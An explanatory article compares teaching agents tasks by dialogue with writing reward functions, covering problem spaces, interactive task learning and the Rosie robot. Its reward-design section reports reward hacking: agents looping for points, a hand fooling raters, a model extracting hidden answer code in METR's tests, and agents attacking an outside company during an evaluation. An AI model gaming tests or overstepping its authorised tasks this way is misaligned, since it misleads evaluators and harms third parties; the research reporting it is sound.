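# Teaching agents goals, prohibitions and stopping conditions by dialogue instead of by reward function

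## What does it mean to teach a task by dialogue instead of by reward?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A task specification tells the agent what its task is. For agents that learn by trial and error, the usual specification is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. The agent tries to maximise the total. Teaching by dialogue is more like explaining a job to a person. An instructor says what to achieve, what the agent must not do and when to stop, and the agent asks about anything it cannot work out for itself.

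Under either method, the agent has to learn what the person wants and then act on it, and it can fail at either step. A cleaning robot may enter the study because it never learned that the study was off limits, or it may have the rule in memory and go in anyway. The two failures need different fixes.

### Tasks as numbers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an action. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward.

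An office robot that collects empty drink cans might have a state that records only whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Nobody tells the robot to recharge when its battery is low. But if the penalties for rescues outweigh the rewards from searching on a low battery, a policy that recharges in time collects more reward, and learning tends towards that policy.

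Many tasks come in episodes, stretches of activity with an end, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze. An episode closes when the agent reaches a terminal state. The quantity to maximise, called the return, is then the sum of the rewards up to the last step T:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Other tasks go on indefinitely, so the sum could grow without limit. Designers therefore multiply each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, which makes the return G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Because chance affects most tasks, the agent maximises the return it would get on average.

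Teaching by reward rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, someone still has to work out which rewards express the intended task.

### Tasks as states and paths

Another tradition, which grew out of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem solving, describes tasks without any reward. *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, by Laird, Mohan and colleagues, starts from Newell's definitions. A problem space is a set of states and a set of operators, each of which takes one state and produces another. (Operators are roughly what reinforcement learning calls actions.) A problem in that space is defined by its initial states, where the agent may begin; its goal states, where the agent should end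 up; and its path constraints, which rule out certain routes. A solution is a path that starts at an initial state, respects the constraints throughout and ends at a goal state.

Under this definition, any path that meets the conditions is as good as any other, and the problem ends once the agent reaches a goal state. An agent with a reward function instead compares total rewards, and a larger total is always better.

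A description of this kind needs a way to tell whether a state is a goal state. Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists this first among the characteristics of a well-structured problem, which has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying that criterion. Simon treated structure as a matter of degree and as relative to the solver's abilities. "Free 200 GB" can be tested by checking the free space the operating system reports, but "Tidy up the shared drive" has no such test.

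### A shared drive

Suppose a team's shared drive is full. It holds 120 GB of caches (temporary files that programs can rebuild), 90 GB of old videos and 150 GB of backups. The administrator writes to a software assistant, "Please free 200 GB." The assistant lists the contents, finds that no category is large enough on its own, and asks which of the three it may delete from. "Caches and old videos," she answers. "Don't touch the backups, and stop once 200 GB is free." The assistant replies that it will clear the caches first and then delete videos until it reaches 200 GB, and she agrees.

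Her first message gives a goal condition, a description of the states of the world that count as success. The assistant's question brings out the authorised scope, the actions she permits for this task, which is narrower than the assistant's access rights. The remark about backups is a prohibition. It matters because backups and videos together come to 240 GB, so an assistant that ignored it could reach the goal without opening the cache folder. The last clause is a stopping condition. An assistant that follows all of this deletes the 120 GB of caches and 80 GB of video, leaving 10 GB of video, but nobody has said which videos to keep.

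| Part of the task | In a problem space | In the conversation | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Initial state | The listing of the full drive | The state in which the episode begins |
| Goal condition | Set of goal states | "Free 200 GB" | A reward for reaching such a state |
| Prohibition | Path constraint | "Don't touch the backups" | A penalty, or the removal of the action from the agent's options |
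| Stopping condition | The path ends at a goal state | "Stop once 200 GB is free" | A terminal state that closes the episode |

The correspondence in the last row is less exact than it looks, because Newell's definition covers only one reason for stopping, reaching the goal. An instructor may also want the work to end at noon, after an error, or because she has changed her mind.

For anyone who writes rewards, the work is in the right-hand column. A reward of one point per gigabyte deleted expresses neither the prohibition nor the stopping condition, so emptying the drive scores 360 points, while the job the administrator wants scores 200. The designer can add a penalty for deleting backups and end the episode at 200 GB, but she has to think of both beforehand and choose the size of the penalty. Such omissions can lead to specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies a specification as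 written without achieving what its author intended.

### Learning what the task is

Interactive task learning is the research programme that studies teaching by conversation. Laird, Gluck and colleagues (2017) set it out in *Interactive Task Learning*, following a 2014 workshop. They describe an agent that learns what defines a task, and not only how to get better at it, through natural exchanges with a person, such as talk and pointing. They point out that most machine learning research takes the definition as given and studies improvement.

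In their chess example, one agent plays on a physical board and must set up the pieces, work out which moves are legal, know when it may castle and recognise checkmate. Another plays in a computer simulation that provides a list of legal moves each turn and signals when the game is over. The second agent could play a legal game by picking moves at random, and it might even become strong. But it would never learn a description of chess that it could give to a person, because the rules are in the software around it. Similarly, an assistant working in a file system that blocks access to the backups would leave them alone without having learned that it should.

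The programme had a practical motive, since nobody can program in advance every task that users will think of, and most users do not program. Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues estimate in *Conversational Learning* that fewer than 1% of people can add new capabilities to their phones or computers. They imagine a user who says, "Whenever it snows at night, set my alarm 30 minutes earlier." If the phone did not know how, it would ask, and the user would explain the steps: open the weather app, look here for the current conditions, subtract 30 minutes from the wake-up time.

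Laird, Gluck and colleagues list several requirements that distinguish this kind of learning from training on large data sets. The agent must learn from very few examples, because a human instructor has limited patience. It must be able to use each instruction immediately, during the conversation. It should also tolerate imperfect instruction, for instance by simulating an instruction before carrying it out, or by trying it and letting the teacher correct the result.

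The first and last of these conflict. An agent that learns from one sentence has to generalise boldly from it, and Laird, Mohan and colleagues justify this by assuming that the instructor is well informed and means to help. Rosie, their instructable robot, treated every instruction as correct. An agent that doubts its teacher will need more evidence, which takes more of the teacher's time.

In 2017 Laird, Gluck and colleagues concluded that deep learning and reinforcement learning were not the core techniques for this kind of teaching, because both needed massive training. That objection is weaker now, because a language model does its massive training beforehand, on general text, and can then follow an instruction it has never seen. But models still have trouble using an instruction immediately, at least when it is a correction. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language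 Feedback* (2026) has a teacher model that knows the answer to a problem give hints to a student model without revealing it. Without extra training, leading models struggled to use such hints in complex reasoning. Training on teacher–student exchanges made them better at it, which suggests that the ability to take correction does not simply come with general ability.

### Three ways to formulate a task

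How the instructor frames a task also affects what the agent has to learn. Laird, Mohan and colleagues distinguish three formulations, and a single task can mix them.

In a problem-space formulation, the instructor describes the goal, the legal actions and the failures, and the agent has to find a solution. This formulation suits puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It is useful when the instructor does not know the solution or would find it tedious to explain. The administrator's instructions are mostly of this type.

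A procedure formulation gives the agent the steps. Laird, Mohan and colleagues point out that few people could work out how to make a four-layer key lime cake by searching through everything one can do with flour and eggs, but most can follow a recipe. The agent may not need a description of the goal, since it can assume that correct steps lead to a correct result. However, it does not know why it performs each step. Suppose the administrator had said only, "Empty the caches, then delete the old videos." In a week when the caches hold 60 GB, the assistant would carry out both steps, free 150 GB and be unable to tell that anything was missing.

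In an optimisation formulation, the agent must maximise or minimise some quantity. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, it must visit every city on a map by the shortest route. An optimisation task can include everything in a problem-space formulation, plus a function to optimise, as in "Free 200 GB and delete as few files as you can". Finding the exact optimum can take a lot of computation, and no known method finds the shortest route quickly once the map is large. In practice, people tend to accept a good route and use the function to guide the search.

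A reward function always states a task in the optimisation form, even if the designer had another form in mind. In dialogue, an instructor can use any of the three forms and switch between them mid-sentence.

### Other ways of teaching

People also teach agents by watching them and rating what they do, rather than by writing a reward function in advance. Laird, Mohan and colleagues call this the simplest kind of information a teacher can give, and the easiest for the teacher to learn to provide. But timing can be a problem. In the computer game *Black & White*, players trained a character with positive and negative feedback, and when a reward came slightly late, the character associated it with the wrong action. A teacher also can't rate behaviour until it has happened, so the administrator could mark down an assistant for deleting a backup only after it had been deleted.

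Demonstrations show the agent what good performance looks like, but they are especially weak at teaching prohibitions, because an agent that sees only correct behaviour has trouble inferring which actions are forbidden. If the assistant watches the administrator clear the caches and most of the videos, it cannot tell whether she spared the backups because they are precious or because she already had her 200 GB, which she could explain in one sentence. A broader version of this point has experimental support. Arabshahi and colleagues report a 2019 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which spoken-style corrections gave an agent substantially more information than preferences between behaviours did, and were easier to give than demonstrations or reward functions. For physical skills, demonstration can work better than description. Tying a knot is hard to put into words, and a teacher may do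 best to show the movement and say which parts of it matter.

A written prompt uses language but is not by itself a dialogue. *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning* (Wray, Taatgen and colleagues) counts only an exchange between two agents as interaction, which excludes single instructions and instructional videos. Some current systems do not meet this definition. Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025) write in *SIL* that robots that take spoken or written commands still mostly execute them passively. Their own system lets the robot ask for clarification and suggest changes to the plan. It completed 90.4% of its tasks, but they measured its advantage only against cut-down versions of the same system, not against other people's robots.

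*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) makes clearer how much a single vague request leaves out, by measuring how well assistants identify a task separately from how well they carry it out. A language model rewrote fully specified tasks in shopping, professional work and command-line computing as vague requests. A simulated user, who knew the full task, answered the assistant's questions. After every turn, the assistant ranked fifteen candidate tasks, including the real one. When the assistant decided to start work, it ranked the real task first in 22% of the shopping cases, 28% of the professional ones and 32% of the command-line ones, averaged over fourteen models. Random guessing would give about 7%. When the shopping tasks were fully specified, the same models scored between 81% and 88%.

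People reached 48% in the same setting. Dai and colleagues report that this beats every model they tested, although a few models scored higher on some kinds of task. They ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the models' scores may be on the low side. GPT-5.4 usually began work within about two turns, and its uncertainty about the task hardly fell in that time. An agent that behaves like this treats the opening message as a one-way prompt, even though it could have a conversation.

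## What goes wrong when a task is written as a reward function?

Suppose the administrator had written her request for the shared drive (120 GB of caches, 90 GB of old videos and 150 GB of backups) as a reward function. For simplicity, each category fills one folder, which the assistant must either delete whole or leave alone. She awards one point per gigabyte freed and subtracts one point per folder deleted, because she wants the assistant to disturb as little as possible.

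She wants the agent to delete the caches and the videos. That frees 210 GB and loses two points, so it scores 208. Deleting everything scores 360 − 3 = 357, so an agent that maximises reward will empty the drive. The agent has learned its reward function correctly and acted on it, but the function never contained what she wanted.

### A penalty is a price

She sees that she forgot the backups and adds a 100-point penalty for deleting them. Emptying the drive still scores 257. Deleting the backup folder earns 150 points for the space and loses one point for the folder, a net gain of 149. The best plan therefore changes only if the penalty is above 149.

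| What the assistant deletes | No penalty | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caches only | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| Caches and videos (intended) | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| Everything | 357 | 257 | 207 |

With a penalty of 150, the intended plan wins by one point. But backups grow, and once they reach 200 GB, deleting them earns 199 points before the penalty and 49 after it. The assistant will then delete them, even though nobody has changed the reward function. The instruction "Don't touch the backups" would still apply, because it doesn't depend on their size.

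If the penalty for an action is finite, the agent will still take the action whenever it earns more than the penalty takes away. The designer could set the penalty at a million points, but then the risk of an accident can outweigh the reward for the job. If any clean-up carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of deleting the backups by mistake, the expected penalty is 1,000 points. The job earns only 208, so the best plan is to do nothing. The designer has to impose a real prohibition outside the reward function, either by removing the action from the agent's options or by using constrained optimisation, in which the agent maximises reward only among policies that respect a separate limit.

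### A reward that keeps paying

If the reward function has no stopping condition, the agent earns a point for the 201st gigabyte just as it did for the first, so it has no reason to stop.

The designer can end the episode once 200 GB is free. If the assistant deletes one folder at a time and there is no penalty, its best plan is now to delete the caches and the backups, which ends the episode with 268 points. A penalty above 60 would prevent that, whereas without the stopping rule it had to be above 149. So she needs to know how the episode ends before she can choose the penalty.

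Suppose also that programs refill the cache folder every week, and that each week of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. An assistant that deletes the caches weekly and touches nothing else never has more than 120 GB free, so its episode never ends. Its return is 119/(1 − 0.9) = 1,190, whereas finishing the job earns 208 once. The agent therefore gets more reward by avoiding the terminal state that was meant to make it stop.

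OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

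The boat race became a standard example of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a collection of about 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. To rule that out, the designers would also have had to require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. In another case, the reward came from people judging whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, instead of from a written function. The hand learned to exploit the raters' limited view by hovering between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object.

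A collection like this shows how many ways there are to get a reward wrong, but not how often designers do, because people collect the striking cases. It also helps explain the causes. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way because an agent learns slowly from a single reward at the end. One form, called potential-based shaping, is safe. It adds reward when the agent makes progress and subtracts it when the agent loses progress, so going round in a loop gains nothing. On the shared drive, this would mean subtracting a point for every gigabyte that fills up again.

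### When is an approximate reward safe?

A designer almost never writes down everything she cares about, so it would be useful to know which omissions are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal answer. They compare a true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the one the agent maximises. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

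J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as the omitted details together don't outweigh any single detail she keeps.

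The drive's reward function with a penalty of 150 fails this test, even though its highest-scoring plan is the right one. Emptying the drive scores 207 and deleting only the caches scores 119, but the administrator would much prefer the second. This matters because a learning agent moves through many policies on its way to the best one and may never reach it. Raising the penalty to 400 lowers the score for emptying the drive to −43, below the score for deleting only the caches. But a policy that follows the intended plan 90% of the time and empties the drive the other 10% scores 0.9 × 208 − 0.1 × 43 = 182.9 on average, which is still higher than the score for deleting only the caches. If the administrator would not accept a 10% chance of losing her backups, the new reward function is also a hackable proxy.

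A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy is hackable when the agent may use any policy, including ones that act at random. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

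The reason is that expected return is linear. It equals the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy is expected to take it. Suppose both reward functions agree on the best and the worst policy, and the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily under both functions. Any third policy is worth as much as the mixture at some λ under the true reward, and at some possibly different λ under the proxy. If the two values of λ differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them is worth more than the third policy under one function and less under the other, so the pair is hackable. This argument needs an agent that can remember its coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion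 for memoryless policies, and even for policies that are already close to the best under the proxy.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the agent has a wide choice of policies. When the agent can choose only from a finite list, such as the policies that never act at random, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant, though a designer may not find it useful.

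Calling a proxy reward "hackable" is also a weak claim. The definition includes harmless cases, such as a dishwashing agent that could score badly at the dishes while solving climate change, which no training run will produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble, and they cite an experiment in which optimising a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases where the true and proxy returns rise together before the true return suddenly collapses, so good early results don't show that a proxy is safe. Their result matters most for attempts to write a reward for a narrow job, such as freeing disk space, that leaves out everything else the administrator cares about. If the full range of policies is open to the agent, such a reward will be hackable.

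### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In the problems described so far, a true reward function existed. Some tasks have no such function if it must be Markov, meaning that the reward depends on the present step and not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in several ways, the simplest being a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses that task if all acceptable policies earn the highest possible return and all others earn less.

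One task that a reward function can't capture is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but the position doesn't record the previous move. The paper's other example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. An equivalent task would be for an assistant to visit two servers in turn, each holding a copy of an archive, and delete one copy while keeping the other. Its state records only which server it is on. Two policies are acceptable (delete on A and keep on B, or the reverse) and two are unacceptable (delete both, or keep both). Whatever the rewards are, the returns of the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same total, because each total counts each action on each server once. So if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the other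 two must earn it as well, and an agent that maximises reward may delete both copies.

The designer could fix this by including in the state whether the other copy still exists, then penalising the agent for deleting the last one. The theorem therefore limits what a reward can express given a particular description of the world. A designer can often get around that limit by adding more history to the description, but this makes the state larger and learning harder.

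Abel and colleagues assume that rewards are Markov and deterministic, that the policies of interest are also deterministic, and that the environment is finite and includes the discount factor γ. They ignore how rewards help or hinder learning, and they judge a reward by the return from the starting state. Under these assumptions, they give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either produces a reward function that expresses the task or reports that none exists. To use it, the designer has to know the environment exactly and be able to specify the acceptable behaviour in advance. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so there may be no reward function that is right for both today's drive and next year's.

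### How well do experts write rewards?

Designers rarely run such an algorithm. They try a reward, watch the agent and adjust. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people design reward functions by trial and error.

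The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. A reward function for this game is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

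Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward function whose optimal policy was not the best policy for the game. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. Each number is plausible on its own. But an agent that stands at the water and drinks collects 0.3 at every step, and the optimal policy under these rewards is to keep drinking for ever.

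Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to this habit of grading states one at a time, which 83% of participants showed. The agent adds up the grades over the whole episode, but only 30% of participants mentioned this. When food and water were in adjacent corners of the grid, 83% of the submitted functions were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested a reward function only on the easier layout would have thought it correct.

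Participants also overfitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier written a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. One participant's discarded function scored about 138,000 over training with such an algorithm, while the submitted one scored about 1,000. In a separate computer experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the ranking of the functions at γ = 0.8 was almost unrelated to their ranking at γ = 0.99.

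The study covered one toy game and one hour's work, and the experimenters shrank the grid after the first 12 participants struggled with it. Professionals with weeks to work on it might do better. But Booth and colleagues could check every answer because the game has a known correct measure of success, which a designer working on a real task usually lacks.

### Gaming the tests in 2026

When an agent writes software, automated tests often serve as the reward function, because nobody has time to read all the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between passing the tests and doing the job. Each of its 30 programming tasks, which range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, has a written description and a set of visible tests that check features one by one. A hidden set checks whether the same features work together, as they would in real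 use. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the difference was larger for smaller models.

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it probably comes from weak models trying to build a working system and failing, which would also explain why the smaller models did worse. In either case, the visible score no longer showed whether a program worked or only passed the visible tests.

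METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found more direct evidence of cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation estimated the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

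The estimate then depends on how the evaluators count those attempts. If the attempts count as failures, which is METR's normal rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. That would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If they count as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

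These results concern scores on a test, not rewards in training, so they don't establish that flawed training rewards taught the model to cheat. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the behaviour may come from unclear instructions.

Confusion about the task cannot explain every case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company during a security evaluation in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand the automated scorer, and that they took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A better description of the task would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack.

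### What rewards do well

The first argument for reward functions is that they specify trade-offs. The can-collecting robot from the previous section earns 1 for each can and loses 3 for each rescue. Ignoring what happens afterwards, a search that should yield one can is worth making if the risk of a flat battery is below one in three. The same two numbers determine the choice in every case of this kind, including ones the designer never thought about. An instructor who says "collect plenty of cans but try not to run out of battery" hasn't specified how much risk a can is worth.

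A reward function also lets a program score millions of attempts, far more than a teacher could supervise, and the agent may find solutions that nobody knew how to describe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol astonished experts and proved pivotal. The same search for unexpected ways to score produced the upside-down Lego block, but in Go any unexpected way to win is valid because the rules define winning completely. Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

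Some failures also come from designers' choices rather than from reward functions themselves. In the hungry-and-thirsty game, a function that gives one point for each step without hunger and zero otherwise states the task correctly. The available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added something to speed up learning. Booth and colleagues suggest keeping two reward functions, one that defines the task and measures success, and another that the designer can adjust freely to help the agent learn. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking its behaviour before deploying it. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wanted.

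## How does an agent learn a goal from conversation?

An agent taught in conversation has to turn sentences into a condition it can check against the world. Rosie, an instructable robot from the University of Michigan, is one example.

Rosie runs on Soar, a general framework for programs that combine memory, reasoning and learning. Rosie's ancestor was Instructo-Soar, which Huffman and Laird described in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*. Instructo-Soar controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks and an electromagnet, and learned tasks such as picking up a block from instructions in English. Rosie has controlled a tabletop arm, a wheeled robot and a larger robot with a jointed arm. On each of them, it represents the world as a list of objects and a list of predicates, which are statements about those objects. The predicate red(x) means that object x is red, and in(x, y) means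 that x is in y. A goal condition is a set of predicates that must all be true.

### One lesson

In *Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger describes how Rosie handles the command "Discard the soda". Rosie has never encountered the verb "discard", so it creates an entry for the verb in its long-term memory for facts. The command mentions one object, and the entry gets one slot, a placeholder that any object can fill.

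Rosie then tries to carry out the task but gets stuck because it has no goal. It asks, "What is the goal?" The instructor answers that the goal is for the soda to be in the garbage, and Rosie turns this into the predicate in(soda, garbage).

Next, Rosie has to work out which parts of the goal belong only to this occasion. It assumes that anything mentioned in both the command and the goal can vary, while anything mentioned only in the goal is fixed. The soda appears in both, so it goes into the slot. The garbage appears only in the goal, so it stays. Soar has a learning mechanism called chunking, which turns the reasoning that got the program unstuck into a rule for future use:

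if the task is discard(x) and y is the garbage, then the goal is in(x, y).

When the instructor later says "Discard the newspaper", Rosie already knows the goal.

Rosie may still not know how to achieve the goal once it has learned what the goal is. It simulates the effects of the actions it knows, searching for a sequence that makes the goal true. If it finds none, it asks what to do next, and the instructor might tell it to pick up the soda. After doing that, Rosie searches again and may find the remaining steps (go to the garbage, put the soda in) by itself. Rosie therefore learns the goal separately from how to achieve it, and it can ask for help with either.

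The rule about slots would also send a dead battery to the garbage, which the instructor may not want. Mininger assumes an expert instructor who knows how to phrase a lesson, and does not address how to recover from bad instructions.

A lesson gets longer when Rosie doesn't understand the words in the answer either. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2012) describes how an early version of Rosie learned the verb "store" when it also did not know "orange" or "in". Rosie kept its unfinished tasks in a stack, which at one point held three items: learn "store", find out the goal of storing, and learn what "in" means. Rosie dealt with the newest item first, because it could not understand the goal until it understood "in", and then returned to the older ones.

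Rosie must link words like "orange" to what its camera detects. It might ask what type of attribute "orange" describes, and the instructor would reply, "a color". The instructor then selects an example object in the camera feed, and Rosie learns which region of its colour measurements the word covers. Rosie doesn't know beforehand what colour words mean, so according to Mohan and colleagues, an instructor could teach it that "red" is a shape.

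### Guessing a goal from one example

Some goals are tedious to describe. In the Eight Puzzle, the player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three board until each is in its proper place. Rosie's version used coloured blocks and matching coloured locations, and describing the finished board took the instructor 69 words. In *Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations* (Kirk, Mininger and Laird, 2016), the instructor arranges the finished board by hand instead. She can ignore the puzzle's rules while she moves the pieces, so she doesn't have to solve it.

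The difficulty is that a finished board shows many things besides the goal. If Rosie includes too many of them, it will fail to recognise other ways of succeeding. If it includes too few, it will count failures as successes. Its algorithm makes a first guess by comparing the board before and after:

1. List the predicates that are true in the initial state, Pᵢ, and in the final state, P_f. Count only the kinds of predicate that have come up in the lesson.
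2. Keep the predicates that have become true: P = P_f − Pᵢ.
3. Collect the set O of all objects that these predicates mention.
4. Go through P_f again and add to P every predicate whose objects all belong to O, even if it has not changed.
5. State the result in English, and let the instructor correct it by saying "ignore" or "attend to".

The fourth step is there because an object's colour or size usually stays the same, but Rosie may need it to tell which object the goal is about.

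The Tower of Hanoi shows how the first guess can go wrong. The player must move a stack of pieces to another location, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Rosie's version has a small block A, a medium block B and a large block C, and the stack must end up on a blue location Z. The instructor builds the stack there.

What has changed? Block C is now on Z, and Z is now below C. But A was on B at the start and still is, and B is still on C. The set O therefore contains only C and Z. The fourth step adds that C is a large block, that Z is a blue location and that Z is larger than C. Leaving out the predicates that merely describe the objects, the hypothesis develops like this:

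| Stage | Relations in the goal |
|---|---|
| First guess | on(C, Z), below(Z, C), larger(Z, C) |
| After "ignore below" and "ignore larger-than" | on(C, Z) |
| After "attend to the blocks" | on(A, B), on(B, C), on(C, Z) |

The first guess contains two unnecessary relations. One restates that C is on Z, and the other compares the size of the location with the size of the block, which is irrelevant to the goal. The missing relations are a more serious problem. Under the rules, Rosie must put the other two blocks on the third location before it can move the large block to Z. If its goal were only on(C, Z), it would count the puzzle as solved when the large block reached Z, on the fourth move of the seven-move solution.

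"Attend to the blocks" fixes this by adding A and B to O. Rosie then repeats the fourth step, which adds the two missing relations. It reports the corrected goal: a small block on a medium block, the medium block on a large block, and the large block on a blue location.

Kirk and colleagues tested the method on four games: the Tower of Hanoi, the Eight Puzzle, Tic-Tac-Toe and the Frogs and Toads puzzle, in which two groups of pieces swap places. After corrections, Rosie had the right goal for all four. From one example of a winning row in Tic-Tac-Toe, it learned that the three locations must lie in a line, so it could recognise every other winning row. If the example contained the opponent's pieces, the instructor had to tell Rosie to ignore the blue blocks.

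Demonstrations reduced the number of words the instructor needed. The reduction was largest for the Eight Puzzle and smallest for the Tower of Hanoi, where the goal is easy to describe and the agent's first guess needs several corrections. The advantage should grow with the size of the puzzle, because a description of a ten-block tower has to mention every block, while the corrections stay the same.

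However, part of the saving came from the limits of Rosie's English. A person could describe the goal of the Eight Puzzle in eight words, "all blocks are on locations with matching colors", but Rosie could not process "all" or "matching". Kirk and colleagues add that an instructor would first have to teach it a word like "matching", and that the words used to teach it should count too. They also measured only words, not the time it takes to think of a description or move the blocks.

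### Why the agent should read the goal back

Rosie can also infer a goal after the instructor has dictated the steps. It tracks what each action makes true or false and keeps whatever is still true at the end. To store a red block, for example, it opens the pantry, picks up the block, puts it in the pantry and closes the door. At the end, the door is no longer open and Rosie is no longer holding the block, so it infers that the goal is to have the block in the pantry and the pantry closed.

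This goes wrong if the lesson includes a step that was necessary only on that occasion. Suppose the instructor teaches "Move the red block to the table" when the block is inside a closed pantry. Rosie opens the pantry, takes the block out and puts it on the table. The pantry is still open, so Rosie concludes that an open pantry is part of the goal. It would then open the pantry whenever anyone asked it to move anything.

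The instructor wouldn't notice this mistake during the lesson, because the block did end up on the table. She would find out only later, when Rosie did something odd in another situation. But if Rosie says it thinks the goal is for the block to be on the table and the pantry to be open, the instructor can answer, "Ignore the pantry," and correct the goal before Rosie acts on it.

The instructor can also catch an omission in the same exchange. When Rosie learns to cook a steak, it puts the steak on the stove, turns the stove on, waits and turns it off. The steak becomes cooked after five seconds, but none of Rosie's actions directly causes that change, so the inferred goal doesn't include the steak being cooked. The goal is only that the steak is on the stove and the stove is off, which could also be true of a raw steak. The instructor can prevent this by including "Wait until the steak is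 cooked" among the steps, or fix it afterwards by saying "Attend to cooked".

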